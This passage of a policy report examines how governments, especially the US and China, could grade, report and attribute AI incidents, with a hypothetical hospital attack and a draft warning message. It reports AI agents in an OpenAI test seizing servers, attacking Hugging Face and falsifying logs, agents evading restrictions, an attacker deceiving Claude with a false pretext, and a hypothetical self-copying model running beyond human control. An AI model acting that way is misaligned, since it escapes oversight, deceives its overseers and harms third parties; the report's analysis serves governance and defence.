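| Influence campaign by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Refer | Severity 4 to 5 as a cluster, gate 5 |
| Websites linked to the GRU that planted false stories for chatbots to learn from | Refer | Severity 4 to 5, gate 5 |

The gates worked well for incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI, like GTG-1002, but much less well for harm that accumulates. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but nobody can say that a particular user would have avoided harm without the chatbot. The severity scale helped little because it is designed to measure casualties and financial losses. It also gave no extra weight to the children among Grok's victims.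 Both incidents were referred because they crossed borders, a condition that incidents involving any product with users around the world will meet.

The paper's framework excludes no domain, yet the team discarded the Israeli case, probably the gravest of the ten, because it was military. The paper also puts the psychological harm below level 4 in one place and gives the combined cases a 4 in another. If the people who designed the scale can give one incident two grades, officials from two hostile governments will too. The designers also chose the ten incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The test is therefore better at exposing gaps in the framework than at proving that it works.

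It exposed gaps in existing laws too. The full version of the paper describes three design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents, and a shorter version adds a fourth:

- Rules that wait for confirmed harm miss dangers that only the developer can see, such as stolen weights.
- Rules that assess each incident alone miss harm that is small in every case and large in total.
- Rules written in legal language are hard to apply under time pressure. Before an official can report an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, someone has to work out which obligations those are and what would count as infringing them.
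- Rules built around events cannot deal with a standing condition, such as chatbots that harm a small share of their users every week. Such a condition sets off the alarm either permanently or never.

The team would treat standing conditions the way banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Doing the same for AI would require an agreed baseline. None exists, so each developer currently decides for itself how much harm is normal.

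### Harm or dangerous event

The most important choice for a cross-border agreement is whether the duty to report begins with harm or with a dangerous event. Most current law requires a report only after harm occurs, and there is a reasonable case for this. Governments that disagree about everything else can still agree on a death count. "Loss of control" is a matter of judgement, and companies will be reluctant to conclude that it has happened to them. An event-based rule will also produce more false alarms, and officials who receive them every week will stop reading the reports.

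Gomez and Machado (2026) argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that an event needs an urgent response when there is little time to intervene, severe and possibly irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of model weights is the clearest example. The developer may discover the theft within hours, but the harm may occur months later in another country. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it results in death or injury, which the developer may never hear about.

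The Hugging Face intrusion supports their argument. Six days before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over a server. If OpenAI had been required to report whenever it could not confirm its control over its agents, it would at least have had to consider that day whether it could confirm this. A rule based on deaths and disrupted infrastructure would not have applied even after the break-in. California's clause on deceptive models might have applied, since the agents falsified logs, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that all this happened during a test.

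Much of the disagreement disappears once the rule also specifies who has to report, because developers can see dangerous events that victims can't. Victims can report the harm itself, as hospitals in the EU already must under the network security directive, NIS2, which allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 for a fuller notification. Developers would report events on a short list modelled on the four diseases. The list has to stay short because agents got past their restrictions often enough in 2026 that a loosely worded trigger would flood any government with reports. Someone would also have to revise the list as models improve.

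### Numbers, clusters, near misses and intent

Numerical thresholds are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but a small difference in harm can change how an incident is classified. An attack that kills 50 people and injures no one falls short of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50. Legal terms such as "serious" avoid this problem, but their meaning is open to dispute, and in a crisis the dispute would be between two governments. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the legal terms and agreeing on measurable stand-ins for them in advance. For instance, a treaty might define "serious disruption" of a hospital as turning away emergency patients for four hours.

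Clustering incidents reveals campaigns that no single event would, but it requires someone who can see incidents across companies, and at present nobody can. A developer can match incidents that involve its own model, but it cannot know that a competitor's model misbehaved in the same way last month. Time windows are also a problem, because the framework has no way to reopen one when new evidence turns up. In the Russian cases, the chain would have broken if a new incident had arrived after the last window closed. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors provided the links between those incidents. Rival governments would be reluctant to share that sort of evidence, so a first agreement should probably deal with single events.

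Near misses reveal a fault before it kills anyone, and civil aviation has long investigated them without assigning blame. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report near misses on their own. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious incident report can include information about them, but in some cases it may reach the AI Office as late as 60 days after the incident is resolved. The objection to requiring reports is that people report near misses only if they don't expect punishment, and a government that admits one to a rival may reveal its weaknesses. An alert that describes the fault without naming the company or the system would reduce this risk.

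The team's easiest choice was to leave intent out of the grade, because an assessor can rarely determine it in the first hours and doesn't need it to decide whether other countries should know. The health rules apply in the same way whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Whether an incident was an accident or an attack matters when choosing a response, but a grade that has to wait for the motive will come after the response. Leaving intent out also makes a report easier to send, since the sender admits only that something went wrong.

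### Grading the hospital case

Suppose each set of rules applied in turn to the hospital case, in which 40 hospitals were down for nine hours, three people died and losses came to $60 million.

| Scheme | Verdict | Time to report | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not covered | None; ten days if covered | Whether the agents count as a high-risk system |
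| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Five days as a cyberattack, ten as a death | Whether the developer suspects its own model |
| SB 53 | Reportable only if someone lost control | 15 days; 24 hours while lives are in danger | The cause, and whose loss of control counts |
| OECD | Serious AI incident | None | Little |
| China's measures | Particularly major, the top level | One hour for critical infrastructure | Whether the losses are direct |
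| US schema | Level 4, or 5 during the attack | None in the schema | When the official grades it |
| UK NCSC | Category 1 or 2 | None in the categories | Whether nine hours is "sustained" |
| DORA, if it covered hospitals | Probably major | Not compared here | How many patients count as clients |
| WHO's questions, by analogy | Notify | 24 hours | Nothing: it is serious and unusual |
| Gomez and colleagues | Refer at gate 5 | None | Little; gate 3 applies first if the developer cannot stop the agents |

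Nearly every scheme treats the incident as grave, but some do so only because of facts that could easily have been different. In the EU, the incident is serious because patients died. The hospitals were working again after nine hours, so the disruption was not irreversible and the two-day deadline does not apply. If all three patients had survived, lawyers would have to argue about injuries and about whether 60 million dollars is serious harm to property. Doctors may also need weeks to establish that the outage caused the deaths, but under the EU's rule a suspected link is enough to require a report.

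The developer can't tell whether California law requires it to report the incident until it knows who was responsible, and nobody knows that yet. If a criminal rented the servers and the agents did what they were told, nobody lost control of them, and three deaths are far too few to count as a catastrophe. If a company in A gave its agents an ordinary task and lost control of them, the incident may be reportable, although the law is concerned with a developer's model and here a customer lost control.

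Suppose B has rules like the EU's and A has rules like California's. B's hospitals report within a day, and B's government regards the attack as one of the worst it has seen. In A, the developer's lawyers conclude that the law does not clearly require a report and advise the company to say nothing until it knows more. B waits for word from A, hears nothing, and so has a new reason to believe that A is hiding something, even though everyone in A has obeyed the law.

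## Warning the other government

In the hospital case, A's government can write to B before it knows who ran the agents. On the first morning, it can say that it has heard about the attack, does not know the cause and is cutting off the servers. Neither country's reporting law requires such a message, because both direct reports to a domestic authority.

Waiting to establish the cause before warning B would take too long. American and Chinese security experts expect some AI incidents to leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Even in slower incidents, an explanation becomes less convincing each day. B's ministers will have met and formed a view, and they may suspect that A has fitted a late account to the evidence. An account sent within hours is more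 credible because A does not yet know what B's investigators have found, and a liar would prefer not to risk being contradicted.

At the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for a hotline between the West and China. If an incident disrupts essential services in several countries, governments could mistake a technical fault for a deliberate act. According to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, governments would use the line to warn each other early, check facts and discuss their response while the cause was still unclear.

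### What to say before the cause is known

Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggests that one government could tell another that an unusual AI operation was accidental, was unauthorised, or is still under investigation. It would often help more to say that it is stopping the operation.

These phrases commit the sender to very different things. "Under investigation" is true from the first minute, but on its own it sounds dismissive. "Unauthorised" means that nobody with the power to order the operation did so, and a minister can honestly say that only after asking every agency that might have acted. "Accidental" means that nobody intended the harm. To know that, A would have to find out who ran the agents and what instructions they had. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had built the models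 and was running the test.

"Being stopped" is the most useful of the four claims because B can check whether the traffic ends. So a first message should begin with what the sender is doing, admit what the sender does not know, and leave any claim that the attack was accidental for later. If A calls the attack an accident on Monday and B learns on Thursday that the operator ordered it, B will not believe A's next message, even if it is true.

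Officials will still have reasons to hold back. An early warning may be wrong, but that risk seems acceptable, since governments already accept a 24-hour deadline for reporting disease outbreaks of unknown cause. A state that ordered the attack could also send the same warning to buy time, though it would gain little if B kept defending its hospitals while reading the message. A warning may also show a rival where a country's companies are weak. This concern is harder to answer, and Triolo told VOA that the durability of an incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

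Messages between people can also be too slow. Jiang worries about a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes that response for an attack and retaliates. If this happens in seconds, the duty officers will learn of it afterwards. They can still influence what their governments do next, which is the main danger in most imaginable cases.

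### How the United States and China agreed on a channel

The United States and China took three years to agree on a channel for such warnings. They held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California, where President Xi Jinping appeared serious about wanting a channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

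The follow-up in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the fact that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. That November the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but then the talks lapsed. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest.

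Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 revived the idea. The company said that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. A month later, just before President Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI but had not yet decided what it would look like.

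At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 3 September, however, Xiao (2026) still dated the last official AI dialogue to May 2024 in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

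Bessent proposed the incident alerts on Sunday 20 September, at a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That was probably wise after Geneva. Xi met Trump in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

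| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

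The versions match almost word for word, except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government was still calling it AI the next day. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, and nobody would describe the agent in the Australian health portal that way. The difference will do no harm while the people who chose the words are in office, but a later official who read the American text literally could conclude that the channel covers nothing that has happened so far.

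The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and the dialogue as a guard against misunderstanding, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits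 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

Relations have since cooled a little. On 30 November the American government warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused it of smearing the country, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. When Metreweli spoke in Doha, neither government had said publicly whether the channel was working.

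### What the two governments have left open

Nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) made this point in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* on the day of the announcement, and the November meetings did not publicly settle it. One hint is that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

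The United States and China could not comply equally well with a rule based on who built the model. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, so people can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. An American company that runs its model on its own servers can check what the model did, but a Chinese company often can't check what downloaded copies of its model did. Washington could therefore send many more warnings than Beijing even if both acted in good faith, and Americans might think China was hiding incidents. The imbalance would be smaller if each government also had to warn the other about incidents on its country's servers or networks, whoever built the model.

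Neither side has named the people who will staff the channel. Triolo thinks it needs dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry already formally covers AI, along with nuclear weapons and missiles. The US government divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, and the Treasury negotiated the channel. A Chinese duty officer with an urgent message would have to choose among at least four American offices.

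The governments have not published a reply time either, so B cannot interpret A's silence. An hour without an answer could mean that A is hiding something or that A has only one person on the night shift. Even a rule requiring only that the recipient acknowledge every message within thirty minutes would help.

The largest gap is in developers' duty to report incidents, because a government can't warn another about an incident it doesn't know about. The main American reporting law is California's, under which reports go to a state emergency office that has no channel to the Chinese government. China's one-hour rule requires much faster reporting, but it applies to operators of critical infrastructure, who are more likely to be an AI agent's victims than its developers.

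### How much the channel should cover

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published about two weeks before the Washington summit, contains the most detailed proposals. Jiang wrote one half and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote the other. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue helps inform official discussions, but neither government has publicly endorsed the two writers' proposals.

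Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell the resulting attack from one that was ordered. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

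Triolo also favours red lines, and hopes the official dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define them for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander quote this but reject it as too much to expect at the next stage. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. Red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

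In War on the Rocks, Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Such measures do not change the balance of power or involve inspection or enforcement. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, proposed them for military AI five years earlier, including standards for notifying other countries about AI-enabled systems. Lonergan concedes that a state can easily abandon a voluntary measure, and that negotiating one can become an end in itself. But a rival's departure from what the two sides have come to expect of each other can serve as an early warning.

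These positions are closer on incidents than on anything else. Even MacCarthy and Schonander would consider a commitment to call outside the scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. The dispute is about whether the governments should also agree on what AI may never do, and the hospital case suggests some caution there. Jiang's proposal would make hospitals protected infrastructure. If A told B that agents on A's territory were attacking hospitals, A would be reporting a possible breach of its own promise, and its lawyers would want to consider that before anyone sent the message. A narrow agreement that covers only warnings, and says that sending one is not an admission, would get warnings sent sooner. Triolo's approach still has one practical advantage, because officials who have already discussed model theft will understand a message about it more quickly.

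Chinese scholars also mostly favour a limited agreement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests joint or parallel exercises, common terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports, provided the exchange is reciprocal, but warns that China would not accept a framework that Washington had defined alone. Beijing is therefore unlikely to simply adopt an American list of triggers, even a sensible one.

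On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call is of little use in a crisis between Washington and Beijing. Unlike the channel between the two governments, however, it includes promises from some of the companies that would hear of an incident first.

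### What earlier hotlines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. One message from June 1967 is close to what a channel for AI incidents would carry. The Americans told Moscow that their carrier aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were taking off only to investigate an attack on an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Washington did not yet have a full account of the attack, but it knew where its own aircraft were going and why. A government that finds someone else's AI agents on its territory has less information to share, because it does not command them.

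The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a closer precedent. American and Soviet ships and aircraft kept meeting at close quarters, and their crews had to act before either government knew what was happening. The agreement gave the two navies common rules and signals for these encounters. For AI, the equivalent would be a short list of standard messages with fixed meanings, which a duty officer could send without drafting anything.

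In 1987 the two countries agreed to add Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' role to crises involving information technology, such as cyberattacks. This is the nearest thing to an AI incident channel that two rivals have built, and it suggests that adding a subject to an existing office is easier than founding a new one. Its record is harder to judge. Lonergan's one example of a cyber warning dates from 31 October 2016, when President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Obama was complaining about a deliberate act against his own country, so the example doesn't show that a government would use such a line to report its own accident, as an AI channel would require.

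China has been a difficult partner on such lines. When an American official tried to call about the Chinese "spy balloon" in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says this kind of silence occurs because junior officers have no power to take the initiative, and nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

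If Freeman is right, neither better equipment nor goodwill among the people on duty will solve the problem, but the leadership could approve the standard messages in advance. An officer in Beijing could then acknowledge a warning, confirm that some servers are in China or announce the time of the next message without waiting for a new decision. The leaders would keep control over everything else. They would also have to let their officers practise. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, and a monthly test message about an invented incident would be an easy way to start.

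None of this would protect the channel if relations between the two governments broke down badly. Russia stopped sharing information about its forces when other governments most wanted it. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it announced that it would no longer provide that information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

### From the developer to the foreign capital

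Several people or agencies at home have to handle a warning before it reaches another country. The incidents of 2026 and the balloon affair show delays at most of these steps.

| Stage | Who has to act | What can hold the news up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inside the company | Engineers tell the leaders responsible for incidents | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to a hacking test and let the test run on |
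| 2. Company to government | Leaders and lawyers tell an authority | OpenAI took 30 days to tell Services Australia, and then wrote to a public mailbox |
| 3. Inside the home government | The authority tells the office that runs the channel | Services Australia took five days to tell the Signals Directorate |
| 4. Across the border | The channel's staff send the message | Washington and Beijing have not said who these people are |
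| 5. Inside the foreign government | The duty officer tells the leaders | Chinese officials may wait days for a decision from the top |

In the Australian case, the news took 35 days to get from OpenAI to the Signals Directorate, although the United States and Australia are allies and OpenAI was willing to admit what had happened.

The first stage deserves the most attention because every later stage depends on it and foreign governments cannot observe it. An engineer who notices strange behaviour during a test has to decide whether it is just part of the test. A company could make reporting easier by asking staff a factual question, such as whether an agent has reached a machine the company does not own. Staff can answer that without judging how serious the incident is.

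Lawyers are the most likely obstacle at the second stage, because a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. A government that wants early reports has to reduce the legal risk of sending them. It could promise that a first report within, say, two hours will not count as an admission, and that the company may correct it without penalty.

The stages can also overlap. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened within a day of sharing what they knew. If the developer is allowed to tell the victim directly and copy the message to its own government, the victim can start to defend itself while officials are still finding the right office to contact. Some governments will dislike this when the other country is a rival, and a Chinese hospital may hesitate to take a call from an American AI company. The two governments could agree in advance which technical facts, such as server addresses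 and times, companies may exchange without asking permission.

Most messages should stay with the duty officers, but Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

### The first message in the hospital case

The first news will probably travel from B to A. B's hospitals notice the attack at once, while the developer in A may see nothing unusual in its records. Suppose that B's duty office writes to A at 04:10, in the second hour of the attack, with a list of server addresses. A's duty office calls the cloud company and the developer, and at 05:00 it sends this:

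> We received your message of 04:10 about AI agents disabling hospital systems in your country. We confirm that the servers you listed are on our territory. We do not yet know who is running the agents or why. Our leadership has not ordered any operation against your hospitals. We are checking whether any of our agencies or contractors is involved. The cloud company is cutting the agents off and expects to finish by 06:30. It is copying the servers' records first. An engineer from the company that built the model is ready to speak to your technical staff now, on the number below. Please send us the address of any other server that is attacking you. If you plan to act against the servers yourselves, please tell us first, because our own hospitals may use some of them. We will write again at 07:00, even if we have learned nothing new.

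The second paragraph will cause the most trouble inside A's government. Its intelligence service will not want to tell a rival that the leadership is checking on its own agencies, and officials will propose a flat denial instead. But at 05:00 nobody in A can honestly speak for every agency and contractor. If one of them later turns out to be responsible, the cautious sentence will still be true, unlike a flat denial. B's analysts will need more than a message to decide whether to believe either version.

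The draft leaves out the word "accident" because A cannot yet support that claim. It also leaves out the developer's name. B probably knows it, but A would gain nothing by implicating a company before anyone has examined the records. A's lawyers will ask for a line denying liability. The agreement that sets up the channel could include that line for all messages, so that B doesn't have to read a disclaimer first in an emergency.

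B can test two of the promises within hours. If the traffic stops by 06:30 and a second message arrives at 07:00, B's ministers will have some reason to keep talking when they meet that morning. If the agents are still running at 07:00 and A has gone quiet, the ministers will have some reason to doubt A's other promises.

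## Establishing who caused the incident

If A keeps both promises, B learns that A can shut down servers, but B still doesn't know who was using them. To find out, B has to answer five questions: which machines carried out the attack, which model the agents ran on, who operated them, who gave the order, and whether anyone intended the harm. Investigators may answer one of these and be unable to answer the next. A minister who hears only that "the attack came from A" may assume the investigators have answered all five.

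Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, draws similar distinctions and points out that the kind of attribution a decision-maker needs depends on the goal. B needs only the server addresses to block the attack. To hold A's government responsible, it must know who stood behind the operator, and that finding also raises legal, policy and political questions.

### What investigators look for

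*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the standard account of this work. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in and what the code did. Operational analysts combine this with other information to work out what kind of attack it was and who could have mounted it. Senior analysts and political leaders then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows through these stages, because a log file can show how an intruder entered but rarely shows the motive, and collecting more log files doesn't necessarily help.

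Machines are the easiest to trace, since the victim can usually see the addresses the attack came from. But attackers may own, rent or hijack a server. Tracing a rented server can lead investigators to the provider's registration records, which are B's best hope in the hospital case, while tracing a hijacked one leads to an innocent owner.

Investigators have used hackers' habits and mistakes to trace attacks from a machine to a person. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, it noted that they switched off their control infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. The same year, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike connected a hacker's online name to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album included pictures of military hats and of an office building that the researcher identified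 as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

Digital traces seldom show who gave the orders. After intrusions at the Pentagon and NASA came to light in 1998, American investigators supplemented the digital evidence with signals intelligence and human sources. They also compared old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible.

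*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2017) reviewed well-known cyberattacks and found no standard method for assessing evidence. The time taken to identify who was responsible also varied widely. The table combines some of those cases with more recent ones involving AI.

| Question | Main evidence | Who holds it | Time taken in real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines? | Network addresses, server records | Victim, cloud company | Often hours or days |
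| Which model? | Usage logs | Developer | Hugging Face: a week after it cut off the agents |
| Which operator? | Account records, habits, mistakes | Developer, cloud company, police | GTG-1002: about ten days. Attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, 2015: about two months |
| On whose orders? | Intercepted messages, human sources | Intelligence agencies | Sony Pictures, 2014: weeks. Theft from Bangladesh's central bank, 2016: about a year |
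| Was the harm intended? | The agents' instructions, the design of the code, the choice of target | Operator, developer | Hugging Face: as soon as OpenAI recognised its own test |

These times measure how long it took someone to name a suspect. Proof that a government is willing to publish can take much longer. American prosecutors took until 2016 to charge Iranians over the 2012 attacks on American banks.

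A cabinet that meets on the morning of an attack will not have most of these answers. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than the investigation, and that attribution gets worse when analysts have less time. Governments do assign more people to a case when the damage is grave, so B can expect its best investigators to work on the hospital attack. They will also have to find out what the attack did. Feakin notes in *Developing a Proportionate Response to a Cyber Incident* that the Saudi authorities took about two weeks just to understand the damage from a 2012 attack on the national oil company.

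### What AI agents change

Rid and Buchanan wrote about human hackers. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) observes that the literature on attribution assumes a person directs each action. The paper proposes rules for states that use autonomous cyber weapons, but does not specify what standard of attribution those rules would need.

Some of the clues investigators use to identify an attacker lose much of their value when the attacker uses AI. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, lists the victim, the intent behind the targeting, tradecraft, tools, infrastructure and traces of identity. Agents affect tradecraft and tools most. They don't take breaks and can write in any language, so working hours and language are weaker evidence of who is behind an attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*,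 points out that if Russian and Chinese hackers ask the same AI to write an attack script, the script will do less to tell them apart. An attacker could also tell an AI to imitate another group's methods. Lohn expects motives, the ownership of servers and the communications of leaders to remain useful, and thinks that AI might shorten investigations by searching through more data than people can.

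Identifying the model may not help much either. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can obtain, and runs it on private machines, the developer has no logs of its use. The model's country of origin is also weak evidence of the attacker's, since a criminal in any country could use the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July break-in.

Even when logs exist, they may identify only an account. The account holder may have given a false name, or someone else may have stolen the password. Users may also lie in the logged conversations, as GTG-1002 did when it told Claude it was testing defences for a security firm.

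Intent is harder to infer from behaviour when AI agents exceed their instructions. Investigators have treated attempts to hide an intrusion as a sign of what the attacker wanted and feared. Rid and Buchanan class altering timestamps in log files as one of the harder and rarer ways to hide an intrusion. But OpenAI's agents falsified logs in an attack that nobody at the company had intended, so altered logs are now weaker evidence that a spy was responsible.

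On the other hand, agents can leave better evidence of intent than people do. Kuehn (2023), in *Whodunit in Cyberspace*, notes that investigators rarely catch attackers in the act and must reconstruct events from traces. A complete log of an agent's instructions and actions would be much closer to catching it in the act. Lohn suggests that investigators could question a captured agent about its purpose, although this would reveal little about the attacker's current plans if the attacker could update the agent remotely.

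The most useful of these records usually belong to the developer, which has a stake in what they show. The developer can blame a customer if the records show that the customer ordered the attack, but it may face lawsuits if they show that the model acted on its own. A developer's report that no human gave the order is therefore more believable, because it goes against the developer's own interests. But the same report helps A's government, which may be able to put pressure on the developer. B should therefore worry less about the developer's motives than about who else had access to the logs.

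There might also be no operator. Generous and colleagues point out that defence planning focuses on human adversaries, state or non-state, and that an AI outside human control would be a new kind of attacker. If a model had copied itself onto rented servers and was running there without anyone's knowledge, nobody would have ordered its actions. B's investigators would find it very hard to tell this case from one in which an operator had hidden well.

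### The false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware struck the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It paralysed IT systems and shut down display monitors before the opening ceremony, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). The malware's file-wiping code closely resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers link to North Korea.

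Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how the security company exposed the deception. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden block, the Rich header, to each program they build, listing the tools used. The header in the Olympic malware exactly matched one from a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both. But the header described a program made with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software, while the code came from Visual Studio 2010 and referred to a Windows component that did not exist in the days of Visual Studio 6. These mismatches showed that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

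Kaspersky also found a version of the malware with a genuine header. The attackers apparently built it less than two hours after they hit hotels in Pyeongchang, and Kaspersky thinks they forgot to forge the header because they were in a hurry.

Kaspersky's analysts spotted the match on 13 February but did not announce a link to Lazarus, because it seemed too good to be true. A day later, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported many leads but no conclusive answer, and raised the possibility of a false flag. By 26 February, American intelligence sources were blaming Russian military spies, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018). Formal charges came 32 months after the attack. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) names two GRU officers whom prosecutors accuse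 of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer.

Kaspersky's discovery removed a reason to blame North Korea, but it did not show that Russia was responsible. A government that exposes a false flag in a crisis may likewise still not know whom to accuse. But if it waited for the analysis before responding, it will at least have avoided retaliating against the wrong country.

An attacker could make an AI false flag harder to expose than the one in the Olympic malware, which was exposed because the malware's header contradicted its code. To frame A for the hospital attack, a third state could rent servers in A and run agents on A's model. Investigators would find no forged component because the servers, agents and model would all be genuine, yet the evidence would wrongly suggest that A was the attacker.

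### How agencies say how sure they are

Britain blamed the GRU for the Olympic attack in the same month as the American charges. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says its cyber agency had "high confidence" that a GRU unit had "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out this and several other attacks.

"Almost certainly" gives a probability, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. An intelligence agency with one informant of unknown reliability might say that a government is probably responsible, but with low confidence. If a better source contradicted the informant, the probability could change a lot. Outside the agencies, "confidence" often means the probability itself, and it has that meaning here.

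British analysts use a fixed scale that assigns a range of percentages to each phrase they use for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, and a "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50 per cent. Without such a scale, one minister may take "likely" to mean barely above 50 per cent and another may take it to mean practically certain.

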